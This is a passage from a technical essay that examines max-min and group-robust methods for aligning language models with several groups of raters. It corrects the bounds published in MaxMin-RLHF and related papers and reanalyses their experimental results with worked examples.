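*D* is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors that describe the responses, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from those vectors. *L* is one divided by the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks, its preferences become more distinctive, or the KL penalty weakens.

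The proof first shows that, with unlimited data, the pooled reward model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares. By the triangle inequality, this average is then at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ away from group *u*'s own probabilities. In the running example, the pooled probability of preferring A to C is 76.3%, which is 0.757 away from group 2's and 0.189 away from group 1's, or 80% and 20% of the 0.946 gap between the groups. Finally, different choice probabilities imply different rewards, which lead to different policies.

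Chakraborty and colleagues originally published a different bound, which replaced $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ with the group's average distance from all the groups, weighted by their shares. That bound doesn't hold in general. Suppose two equally large groups prefer a response with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a third group prefers it with a probability of 50%. The pooled probability is also 50%, so the third group loses nothing from pooling, even though its probability is 0.4 away from each of the others. Rui Yang and Han Zhao found an error in the proof, and a version from December 2024 adds the condition that ε be positive, which excludes groups in the middle.

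The corrected proof still has gaps. It shows that the alignment gap depends on the square of the difference in rewards, but then uses $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared. For a group with ε = 0.1 and a 10% share, the correct factor would be 0.0081 instead of 0.09. The proof also leaves out the normaliser when it converts rewards into policies. And it assumes that a single set of rewards can reproduce the pooled probabilities, which isn't true in the running example. In the pooled data, A beats C 76% of the time and C beats B 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A would then have to beat B 93% of the time, but it does so only 80% of the time.

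Even if we accept the formula, it gives a bound too low to be a useful estimate of the gap. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a separate feature for each response, the bound for group 2 is less than a millionth, while the true gap is 6.8. This is because the best policy for group 2 gives A a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the formula divides by *L*. A language model gives most long responses a far smaller probability than that.

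### What follows for maximin

There is a simpler way to calculate the gap. If we put all the weight on group *u* in the formula for the best policy under fixed weights, the gap of any policy π is exactly

$$\text{gap}_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u)$$

where $\pi_u$ is the group's own best policy. The gap is zero only if π equals $\pi_u$. If two groups have different best policies, every shared policy therefore leaves at least one of them with a gap, however the developer trained it. The table shows the gaps in the running example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

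| Shared policy | Gap for group 1 | Gap for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pooled reward | 0.97 | 6.79 |
| Trained on the average utility per person | 0.15 | 8.49 |
| Max-min | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Group 2's own best | 9.96 | 0 |

Max-min more than triples group 1's gap and roughly halves group 2's. The theorem does not settle the moral question of whether that is an improvement. A utilitarian could accept the proof, agree that pooling loses information, and use the separate reward models to train on the average utility per person. In this example, that would leave group 2 even worse off than pooling does.

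With two groups, ε is the distance between them, so the theorem's bound applies to both the minority and the majority, with a smaller factor for the majority.

The theorem is a reason to learn the groups' preferences separately, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim to derive maximin from it. They observe that separate reward models still leave open how to train one policy for everybody, and they adopt the egalitarian rule to settle that question. The case for maximin therefore has to come from arguments for giving priority to the worst-off.

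### Short reviews and positive reviews

The smaller experiment uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% prefer whichever of two reviews a sentiment classifier scores as more positive, and the other 20% prefer the shorter one. Training on a pooled reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

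Unlike in the running example, neither group minds what the other wants, so a short, positive review gives both what they like. It is as if the model could write a response worth 10 to each group. The utilitarian rule, the Nash product and maximin would all choose that response, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them handles a real conflict best. An appendix applies the method to a vehicle delivering goods to two groups on a grid, where one route can also serve both.

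Pooling alone doesn't explain the long reviews. Suppose raters toss a coin when two reviews are equally good on the one thing they care about. Given two equally positive reviews, the pooled data would favour the shorter one 60% of the time, because the minority always chooses it and the majority splits evenly. The pooled reward model would therefore learn to reward brevity, though less than positivity. If the reference policy wrote short positive, long positive, short negative and long negative reviews equally often, training at β = 1 would make 91% of the reviews positive and 65% short. At β = 0.2, about 95% would be both positive and short. The pooled model in the experiment may have written longer reviews than this because the KL penalty kept it close to the reference policy, or because longer reviews gave the classifier more positive words to count.

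Chakraborty and colleagues compare the max-min model with the pooled one and the untrained baseline, but not with a policy trained on a fixed average of the two groups' separate rewards. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from fitting the rewards separately and how much from concentrating on the worst-off group. Son and colleagues did include fixed equal weights in their decoding experiment, and solving for the weights instead added little.

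### Pooled accuracy when one group is small

The larger experiment uses Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 playing the raters. There are three pairs of groups, each with its own instruction:

| Pair | Group A prefers | Group B prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers an elementary school student could easily understand | Answers only a PhD student in the field could understand |
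| 2 | Concise answers | Very informative answers with full background |
| 3 | Friendly, funny answers | Unfriendly answers |

These instructions conflict much more than the ones about film reviews. For the first pair, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the proportion of raters from each group and measured how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall |
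|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices happens by the time one group is twice as large as the other. At 2:1 the model predicts those choices slightly less well than a coin toss would, and at 10:1 it is wrong 58% of the time. The gain in accuracy on the majority's choices is much smaller than this drop.

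The overall figure counts the two groups equally. If we weight them 10 to 1 instead, the accuracy in the last row is 0.689, almost the same as in the balanced case. A developer who tests her reward model on raters drawn in the same proportions as her training data would see no sign of a problem.

In the balanced row, one reward model does surprisingly well for two groups that are supposed to want opposite things. When the groups disagree about a pair, the model can match only one group's choice. So if both groups judged the same pairs, accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704 mean that they agreed on at least 37% of them. Presumably, some answers are better for both children and PhD students.

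A group can also do badly without being small. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted one group's choices with 56% accuracy and the other two groups' with 40% and 41%. They call the best-served group the majority, although it was no larger than the others. Fitting a separate model to each of three clusters raised the accuracies to between 64% and 73%. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, each group had only about 80 test comparisons, and they didn't train a policy. The study therefore adds only a little to the evidence against pooling and provides no evidence about maximin.

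### The win rates

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the trained models by asking GPT-4 whether each group would prefer the trained model's answer to one from the original Tulu 2. The table gives the percentage of wins for the max-min model and for models trained on a pooled reward at each ratio.

| Training | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
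| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

For the minority B groups, max-min's average lead is largest over the 10:1 pooled model, which it beats by 14.9, 10.0 and 10.6 percentage points. But the two models learned from different data. The only training data the paper describes for max-min in this experiment come from 60 users split evenly between two groups, and it gives no max-min result for Tulu 2 on unequal groups.

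Part of the lead therefore comes from the balanced data. When the pooled data go from 1:1 to 10:1 and the method stays the same, the B groups' win rates fall by an average of 7.5 points, nearly two-thirds of max-min's average lead of 11.8 points. A developer who knows the groups could get that part of the lead with ordinary training, by collecting equal numbers of comparisons from each group or by giving the minority's comparisons more weight.

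Only the comparison with the balanced row tests the method itself. Max-min gains between 0.8 and 8.0 points over that row, with an average of 2.9. The gain is largest for readers who want PhD-level answers and smallest for those who want concise ones.

These gains are small compared with the uncertainty. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so a win rate of 55% has a standard error of 7 points if the verdicts are independent. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 10 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to win on the same prompts, so even the 8-point gain could easily be chance. With about 2,200 prompts, a 3-point gain would be twice its standard error.

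Some of the figures can't be simple counts out of 50. A win rate of 57.78%, for example, would mean 28.89 wins, so the evaluation probably dropped some verdicts or averaged several per prompt. Averaging would reduce the effect of GPT-4's inconsistency, but 50 prompts would still be a small sample.

All six gains over the balanced model are positive, which is slight evidence in the method's favour. They aren't six independent tests, though, because each pair of groups judges the same two models, so luck in one training run can affect both groups' results.

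If the gains are real, they are also not quite what one would expect from the theory. In the running example, moving from the pooled policy to the max-min policy makes group 1 much worse off, whereas here both groups in every pair do better. The pooled model must then have missed improvements that would have left neither group worse off. Fitting the groups' rewards separately may have helped to find them. That would be useful, but any rule that respects the Pareto conditions would favor those improvements, and they don't show how much the better-off should give up for the worst-off.

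GPT-4 also simulates the raters in training and judges the responses in the evaluation. If it simulates the preferences of a reader with a PhD inaccurately, the model is trained on those errors and then scores well for reproducing them. The win rates measure how well the model satisfies GPT-4's simulation of each group's preferences, which may differ noticeably from what the group's actual members would choose.

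### Later runs

Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might write answers that bring opposed groups closer together, or it might exploit errors in the reward models more effectively. Mukherjee and colleagues later repeated the film-review experiment with GPT-2 and added one on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but these models are even smaller, so the results don't settle the question.

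They also changed the preferences. In their film-review experiment, the majority wants short reviews, while the minority gives positivity a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the mathematics experiment, both groups give correct answers a weight of 20%. The majority gives the remaining 80% to brevity, and the minority gives it to step-by-step, Socratic explanation. Brevity conflicts with lengthy explanation, so the mathematics experiment is a harder test of max-min training than the film reviews are.

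Both experiments use formulas and automatic scorers instead of human raters. The max-min policy trained on learned rewards usually lost to one trained on the true scores. With a minority of 20%, it won 24% of the comparisons on film reviews and 32% on mathematics, judged by the minority's own score. Errors in the learned rewards are the likely cause, since the two policies have the same objective. Those errors tend to grow as the minority gets smaller.

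## Choosing the groups and learning from small ones

Max-min training can help only the groups the developer lists, and only as far as she knows what they want. A longer list protects more people but leaves fewer comparisons for learning each group's preferences.

### What a group average hides

Suppose group 1 in the running example consists of two equal halves. Both give A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0, but C is worth 10 to the first half and 4 to the second. Group 1's average utilities for A, B and C are still 10, 0 and 7, so a developer who lists two groups gets the usual solution, C with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. Group 1's expected utility of 5.83 averages 8.33 for the first half and 3.33 for the second. The second half is worse off than group 2, but this doesn't affect the solution because the calculation uses only group 1's average.

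If she lists the halves separately and gives A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the problem becomes

$$\max_{a+b+c=1} \; \min\{\,10a + 10c,\;\; 10a + 4c,\;\; 10b + 5c\,\}$$

The first half never does worse than the second, so only the last two terms matter. With a weight of 1/2 on each of them, A and B score 5 and C scores 4.5, so no policy can give every group more than 5. Tossing a coin between A and B gives everyone exactly 5. The policy no longer includes the compromise response, so every answer is now worth 10 to some people and 0 to the others.

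The minimum falls from 5.83 to 5 because a group's average is never below the lowest average among its parts. Dividing groups further can therefore lower the max-min value but never raise it.

A group's size makes no difference here. Suppose only one person in a thousand values C at 4, and the rest of group 1 value it at 10. With two groups on the list, the best policy gives C about two-thirds of the time and B otherwise. This policy is worth about 2.67 to her and 6.67 to everyone else. Listing her as a separate group would still change the policy to a coin toss between A and B. She would gain about 2.33, and everyone else would lose about 1.67. People with unusual preferences therefore have a reason to ask for their own group.

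Dividing a group into identical parts, by contrast, has no effect on maximin. This is an advantage over an average that counts each listed group equally. If the developer listed group 2 twice, the option with the highest average would change from C to B, with B scoring 6.67 and C 5.67.

### Labels, clusters and individuals

The table shows how the same population fares under different lists. Each half of group 1 is 40% of the population, and group 2 is 20%. The last two rows use no list and maximise the average utility of whichever people are worst off.

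| Who counts as a group | Best policy | Group 1, first half | Group 1, second half | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels unrelated to preferences | A always | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 5/6 C, 1/6 B | 8.33 | 3.33 | 5.83 |
| All three parts, or every individual | 1/2 A, 1/2 B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No list, worst-off half | A always | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| No list, worst-off fifth | 1/2 A, 1/2 B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

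Demographic labels such as age, religion or country are easy to explain and audit. Maximin over these labels protects each group's average, so it helps people with minority preferences only if they are concentrated under one label. In the first row, each label covers the same mixture of people, so maximin gives the same result as the utilitarian rule. If both halves of group 1 are spread evenly across labels, A is the best response for every label unless a label has more than 37.5% group 2 members.

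Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, defend using labels to define and audit a population, but warn against assuming that everyone under a label shares one view. They also show that an accurate aggregate can hide large errors about each group. Suppose two equally large groups choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80% respectively. The model matches the overall figure of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

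Combining labels exposes some of these differences, but it leaves fewer raters in each group. Five age bands, two genders and six religions make 60 groups, so 3,000 raters would average only 50 per group, and some groups would have far fewer. The minimum is also especially sensitive to noise. If 60 groups all had the same true utility and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate would be about 2.3 too low on average, compared with 0.56 for two groups. Training would then concentrate on a group whose estimate was lowest only by chance.

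Clustering raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids relying on labels unrelated to preferences. It protects people who share a common pattern of choices, but anyone with a rare pattern is placed in the nearest cluster, where the average can hide her preferences. With two clusters, both halves of group 1 would probably be placed together, since both strongly prefer A and C to B. A third cluster could separate them, so who gets protected depends partly on the number of clusters.

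Treating each rater as a separate group avoids averaging one person's preferences with another's. But ten comparisons are too few to estimate a rater's rewards well, and one rater who is careless or impossible to please can determine the policy for everybody. This approach also helps people who were never asked only if they happen to resemble someone who was.

### Protecting groups that nobody has named

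A developer may have no group labels, or may not trust them. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues addressed this problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), before anyone applied maximin to language models. They studied systems that retrain on their users' data. If such a system serves a minority badly, some members of that minority leave, the next round of data contains fewer of them, and training on the average loss serves those who remain even worse.

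Their remedy is to minimise the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a fixed distance of the original. The distance depends on the smallest group that the developer wants to protect, and she doesn't need to know who belongs to it. A simpler relative of this idea, written in utilities for *n* people, is

$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \, \mathbb{E}_\pi[u_i], \qquad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

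This maximises the average utility of the worst-off share α of the population. At α = 1 it is the utilitarian rule, and at α = 1/*n* it is maximin over individuals. In the divided population above, the best policy is A when α is above 40% and the coin toss when α is below 40%. A group smaller than α can still do badly, because better-off people fill the rest of the worst-off share and raise its average.

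The method has another weakness when applied to training losses. A comparison can have a high loss because the model serves the rater badly or because she marked it carelessly. Without labels or repeated marks, the two cases look alike, so putting more weight on high losses also puts more weight on mistakes.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) applies a related idea to users who want different mixtures of objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one model that is given the desired mixture in its prompt, for instance 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Earlier methods of this kind drew the training mixtures from a fixed distribution. In the paper's tests, a distribution concentrated on balanced mixtures worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness, where extreme mixtures worked better.

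MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. If *w* is a mixture and *p* a distribution over mixtures, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\Big[\sum_m w_m \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w)}[r_m(x,y)]\Big]$$

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw mixtures from the current distribution, let the model respond, and compute each response's weighted reward.
2. Shift the distribution towards the mixtures that received the lowest rewards.
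3. Draw new mixtures from the shifted distribution and update the model on them.

Lee and colleagues tested it on two dialogue datasets and a summarisation task, with up to three objectives. They report that it gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and trained in 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time of the fastest alternative. The largest gains came on mixtures that a fixed distribution had covered poorly.

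The objective shifts the distribution towards mixtures with low rewards, which aren't always the ones with the most room for improvement. Suppose the two groups' utilities in the original running example are two objectives. Even a perfect model earns only 5.83, its lowest reward for any mixture, for a user who puts 5/12 of the weight on the first objective. If the model wrongly gives C to a user who puts 90% of the weight on the first objective, she gets 6.8 when A would give her 9. The distribution still shifts towards the user at 5.83, whose reward can't be improved.

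MAESTRO protects mixtures of the listed objectives, whoever holds them. It doesn't protect people who care about something that isn't on the list or who can't express what they want as percentages.

### When a minority supplies few comparisons

Even a well-chosen group gets little protection if its reward model is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated MaxMin-RLHF's film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and the two groups reached rough parity under max-min training only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

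A group's share has no effect on maximin when the rewards are known, so the problem with small groups comes from estimating their rewards. When each group has its own reward model, the error in group *g*'s rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from that group. If a 1% minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error is about ten times what it would be if it had supplied all 10,000.

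In the running example, group 2 prefers C to A 99.3% of the time. If we collect 100 comparisons from the group, all of this pair, there is a 51% chance that every mark favours C. When marks are perfectly consistent, the training settings determine how much the group appears to have at stake, so even 100 comparisons can fail to reveal how much it actually has at stake.

### Sharing features between groups

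SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy, assumes that the groups care about some of the same traits in different proportions. Group *g*'s reward is

$$r_g(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B \, w_g$$

Here φ is a list of *d* numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. The matrix *B* turns these numbers into scores for *K* traits, such as brevity or a positive tone. The group's weights $w_g$, which are non-negative and sum to one, set how much each trait matters to the group. All the data help to fit *B*. The GPT-2 model in the film-review experiment produces 768 numbers per response. With two traits and *B* known, a minority's own data would have to determine only one number instead of 768, because the two weights sum to one.

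Leaving out constants and a regularisation term, the paper gives these bounds on the error in a group's reward parameters, which hold with probability 1 − δ:

$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_g}} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where *N* is the total number of comparisons. For a 1% minority, the second is ten times smaller.

The second bound can't hold as stated. If a group supplied no comparisons, its weights could take any value without affecting the fit, yet the bound would still shrink as other groups' data accumulated. The proof adds up each group's error on its own comparisons, then treats the total as one group's error on all groups' comparisons. A correct bound would probably have a term for *B* that shrinks with all the data and a term for $w_g$ that shrinks only with the group's own data.

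Sharing also restricts the rewards only if there are fewer traits than groups. With two groups and two traits, *B* can give each group its own column, so the shared model can represent exactly the same rewards as two separate linear models and has the same best fit. All three of the paper's experiments have two groups and at least two traits, so any improvement must come from how training proceeds. For example, training may stop before the fit is complete, while the majority's data still influence the minority's rewards.

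The paper also claims to prove that the shared method leads to better policies. The theorem assumes that every reward model under consideration gives all the responses to at least one prompt scores that differ from each other by some minimum amount. But one of those models scores every response zero, so the assumption never holds.

The experiments therefore have to be judged on their own results. The table gives the minority's average score, computed from the true preferences, after max-min training on each kind of reward model.

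| Minority share | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gives the minority 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On film reviews, sharing helps at every minority proportion tested. On mathematics, it helps up to 10%, but separate models do better at 15% and 20%, where the minority has more data of its own.

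The mathematics results are also erratic. With separate models, a 1% minority does much better than a 5% minority. The reported errors of about 0.003 are far too small to explain this, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. At 5%, the shared method more than doubles the minority's score, but much of that difference may be due to one bad run.

Maximin should raise the lowest score, which isn't always the minority's. On film reviews with separate models, the majority scored lower than the minority at every share. At a share of 1%, the majority scored 0.445 and the minority 0.590. Sharing raised the majority's score to 0.693, so the lowest score improved by more than the minority's did.

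The third task, a dialogue experiment, shows the opposite. The majority weighted harmlessness at 70% and helpfulness at 30%, while the minority wanted only helpfulness. At a minority share of 1%, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was already worse off, so the shared method did worse under the egalitarian rule, even though Mukherjee and colleagues count the result in the method's favour.

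### What the entropy lemma would need

To estimate how many comparisons max-min training requires, the paper relies on its lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. Adding a constant to one group's rewards made this lemma fail. Group *g*'s penalised reward under any policy π equals $\beta \log Z_g$, the penalised reward of its ideal policy $\pi_g$, minus the group's alignment gap, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g)$. The proof drops $\log Z_g$, which is valid only if this term is the same for every group. A developer could ensure this by subtracting $\beta \log Z_g$ from each group's rewards. Each group's ideal policy would then score zero, and the worst-off group would be the one furthest below its own best score.

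The lemma still fails with this normalisation. The next step replaces the average of $-\log \pi_g$ over the shared policy's responses with its average over the group's ideal responses, which is the entropy, and these two averages can be very different. If we add a third group to the running example that is indifferent between A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, its ideal policy is uniform and has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three responses. Yet this group is the best off of the three under the max-min policy, because no policy can leave it more than 1.10 short of its best, while the max-min policy leaves groups 1 and 2 about 3.5 short.

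The paper's sample-size theorem also relies on entropy. When the gap between the groups' entropies is large, the number of comparisons required grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap, so halving the gap multiplies that number by sixteen. Because entropy doesn't identify the worst-off group, a developer can't use this formula to plan how much data to collect.

### Whose marks to collect

The developer can often still choose whom to ask. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons and all groups are equally hard to learn, the largest error is smallest when every group supplies the same number of comparisons, whatever its share of the population. For example, if a minority is 1% of the population, a proportional sample of 10,000 comparisons includes 100 from the minority. Raising that to 5,000 while keeping the total fixed cuts the minority's error by a factor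 of about seven and raises the majority's by only 41%.

Ding and colleagues study a finer version of this choice, in which they decide which of an AI model's predicted labels to replace with people's true answers. Utility again means how accurately the labels represent a person. They prove that choosing labels to maximise the equal-weight average can miss a requirement that the budget could have met. Suppose two people have one comparison each and utilities of 0.1 and 0.05, and a true answer raises either person's utility to 1. If the budget covers only one answer, buying the second person's gives the highest average. But this fails a requirement that the first person reach 1, which buying the first person's answer would have met.

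The theorem supports setting requirements for particular groups, but it doesn't show that averaging neglects the worst-off. In this example maximin also chooses the second person's answer, because that leaves a minimum of 0.1 instead of 0.05. The two rules differ when the worse-off person would gain less. If one answer could raise either one person from 0.6 to 0.9 or another from 0.4 to 0.6, averaging favours helping the first person and maximin favours helping the second.

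Another of their theorems connects power means to maximin. If only one way of spending the budget gives the highest minimum, a sufficiently negative exponent selects it, whatever positive weights people have. The exponent may have to be extreme. For 75 people with equal weights, if the best minimum is 0.88 and the next best is 0.87, the theorem guarantees the maximin choice only for exponents below about −590, while the experiments use −5.

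Their algorithm has to estimate the value of an answer before buying it. If the AI model gives a probability *p* that the person prefers the first response, and three larger models give an average probability μ, the expected squared error is

$$\mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

At each step, the algorithm collects the answer that most increases estimated welfare, then updates the utility of the person who gave it. Each further answer from the same person adds no more than the one before, so these step-by-step choices are exactly optimal for the estimated objective. They may still be poor if the larger models share the small model's mistakes about a group.

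Results from OpinionQA, a collection of real Americans' survey answers, show how much these estimates matter. The table gives results for 895 people in the Midwest, with a budget of 20% of the answers. "With priorities" means an exponent of −5 and double weight for a randomly chosen tenth of the respondents.

| Method | Average utility (%) | Lowest tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 42.7 | 23.9 |
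| Random choice | 54.3 | 35.8 |
| Algorithm, plain average | 58.4 | 39.8 |
| Algorithm, with priorities | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of errors, plain average | 62.7 | 44.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of errors, with priorities | 62.7 | 59.8 |

With perfect knowledge of where the errors are, the priorities raise the lowest tenth by more than 15 points. The average rises by exactly 20 points with or without them, so every purchased answer must have replaced a completely wrong prediction. The budget could not cover all such predictions, so the developer could choose whose to correct without lowering the average. For the algorithm, which has to guess where the errors are, the same priorities raise the lowest tenth by less than one point in this region and by 0.9 to 3.3 points in the other three.

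Ding and colleagues then trained models on the labels for their simulated personas, again with a budget of 20%. With priorities, the models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought. Thirteen people also ranked written responses in a small test. The model trained on labels the algorithm chose for the plain average had an average rank of 2.30, against 2.75 for the model trained on randomly chosen labels. The participants judged how well a response suited a described persona, so the test doesn't show whether people with those preferences would have been satisfied.

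## Training a model that is told which group is asking

Every policy so far gives both groups the same probability of each response. If the model is told which group is asking, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and each group gets 10. This policy is the best one under maximin, leximin and the utilitarian rule, so the developer no longer has to choose between the rules.

Let $\pi(\cdot \mid x, g)$ be the policy for a prompt *x* from group *g*. The max-min objective becomes

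$$\max_\pi \min_g \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, g)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, g)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big)$$

Each group's term now depends only on that group's own policy, so improving one group's policy doesn't make the others worse off, and giving every group its best policy solves the problem. Added constants also stop causing trouble, because they can still change which group comes last but not which policy is best for any group. In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, group 1 expects 9.86 and group 2 expects 9.97, whereas the shared max-min policy gives each of them 5.56.

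### When the groups still need a compromise

Sometimes one output has to serve everybody. A health ministry that publishes a single leaflet can't print A for some readers and B for others. A lottery doesn't help much either, because every reader gets the same draw. So a developer who cares about the worst-off has good reason to print C.

Sometimes the model doesn't know who is asking, for example when someone uses a library computer without logging in. The model could guess her group from the way she writes. If its guesses are right 80% of the time for both groups, each group gets 8 on average, but one person in five gets a response worth nothing to her. If they are right less than 58% of the time, the shared lottery is better for both groups.

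The model can also show several responses and let the user choose. Offering both A and B gives everyone 10, with no need to know anyone's group. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) measure how often a random user likes at least one of *k* responses as much as a single response from a rival model. The highest rate any method can guarantee is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is one half for a single response, two-thirds for two and 90% for nine.

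A model can reach this rate by drawing *k* independent responses from one policy, but only if it was trained for that use. In the running example, Nash learning from human feedback would always give A, because 80% of people prefer it, so a second draw would produce another A. The guarantee also concerns the population as a whole. It requires a policy to include a response only if that response is the favourite of more than 1/(*k* + 1) of users. Group 2, at 20%, passes this threshold only when the model offers five or more responses.

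The conflict also returns when people object to what others receive. Suppose A mocks group 2's religion, and each member of group 2 loses 6 if the model gives A to group 1. If the model gives each group its favourite, group 2 is left with 4. The maximin policy always gives B to group 2. It gives A to group 1 a third of the time and C otherwise, so each group expects 8. A developer has to decide whether to count such objections. They are closer to what Sen calls opinions than to interests, and counting them gives one group some control over what another may read.

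### Group Robust Preference Optimization

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a model that reads the group's name or description as part of the prompt. Their method builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model.

DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. That formula turns rewards into a policy, and solving it for the reward gives

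$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. If a rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry probability of her choice is then $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, with

$$h_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

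The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, which is small when the policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Group Robust Preference Optimization computes the average loss $L_g(\pi)$ within each group and minimises the largest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

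1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the weight of the rater's group by $e^{\eta \ell N / N_g}$, where *N* is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from that group, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the model on this comparison, with a step proportional to $w_g N / N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for drawing small groups less often. If a group supplies a fifth of the comparisons, the factor multiplies its updates by five.

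Ramesh and colleagues prove that after *T* steps, the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, which holds if the developer trains only the network's last layer. The result applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, but the algorithm returns those from the last step. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{N/N_g}$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $N_g$ is the number from the smallest group. With two groups, it is about seven times larger when one supplies 1% of the data than when each supplies half.

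Because minimising the largest loss may raise the average loss, Ramesh and colleagues also offer the version with the trade-off term χ. In effect, it gives each group a weight of $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi w_g$, where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight that the developer chooses. If there are two groups, each with a fixed weight of one half, and χ = 0.5, neither group's weight can fall below 25%.

It isn't obvious why a model that knows the group needs a maximum over groups. One of the paper's lemmas shows that taking the minimum over groups' penalised rewards leaves the solution unchanged, with each group still getting its own best policy. Ramesh and colleagues then claim that substituting this policy into the ordinary way of fitting rewards produces the worst-group loss. But the policy formula is the ordinary one, so the substitution gives the ordinary DPO loss. The maximum has to be added explicitly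 when fitting the rewards.

The maximum does make a difference when training is imperfect. The groups share one network's parameters, some groups supply few comparisons, and training may stop before the model has learned what every group wants. Giving more weight to a group whose preferences the model has learned less well can then help the model learn them.

### Where the worst-group loss comes from

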